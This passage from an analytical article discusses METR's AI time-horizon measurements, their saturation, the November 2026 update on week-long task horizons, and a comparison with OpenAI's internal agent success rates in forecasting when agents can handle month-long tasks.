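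The larger suite had the same problem with longer tasks. Of its 31 longest tasks, 5 had measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. METR described the suite as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a month after introducing it. By May, Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper edge of METR's measurement range, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The seven-month forecast for that spring was a time horizon of about four hours.

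Saturation can also hide progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. The tasks were very well specified, which suits agents, so they don't establish a horizon of weeks, but they make it less likely that the errors in the newest measurements all overstate what the models can do.

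### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements of public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times, and more open-ended ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It also reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. These are press accounts of METR's results, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they agree with the earlier measurements. If a work week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled 5.3 times in about 18 months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to GPT-6 Astra's 40, or once every three and a half months. At the seven-month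 rate, it would have reached about six hours by September 2026.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024, so the figures are not evidence that growth sped up again during 2026. But the two estimates use different tasks and models, and the difference could easily be noise.

The forecast for month-long tasks now looks too late. A 167-hour horizon is about two doublings from 40 hours. Agents would reach it around April 2027 at the reported rate, and in November 2027 even if growth returned to one doubling every 212 days. Both dates are before the start of the forecast range in either version. But the 40-hour estimate depends on long tasks, and METR's earlier analysis found that estimated human times are often wrong by a factor of two or more. If the true horizon were a quarter as long, the two dates would move to about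 November 2027 and January 2029.

The update also included tests of work that requires judgment, two of which Newsroom America describes, relaying MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training that rewards checkable answers is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has called for more open-ended testing, welcomed the change and wasn't surprised by the results.

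These tests show that a model can complete a week-long programming task and still do poorly at a shorter task that depends on taste. They don't measure how fast judgment is improving, so they can't show whether the gap is closing.

### Horizons in OpenAI's own research

Another comparison comes from work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

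| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded less than half the time even on the shorter tasks, so their 50% horizon was at most two or three hours in October, while METR's estimate was about a work week. Success also varied with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

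*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data like these to argue that METR's horizons measure only benchmark performance. According to the essay, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The objection is strong where it concerns the absolute length of the horizons. Part of the gap may arise because the organisations base task lengths on different people's working times. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so a task that takes them two hours could take the newcomers in METR's baselines much longer.

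The estimated growth rate depends on the success threshold. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling but faster than the seven-month estimate. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Both 80% figures are rough, because they extend the curves far below the shortest tasks in the table, which take two hours.
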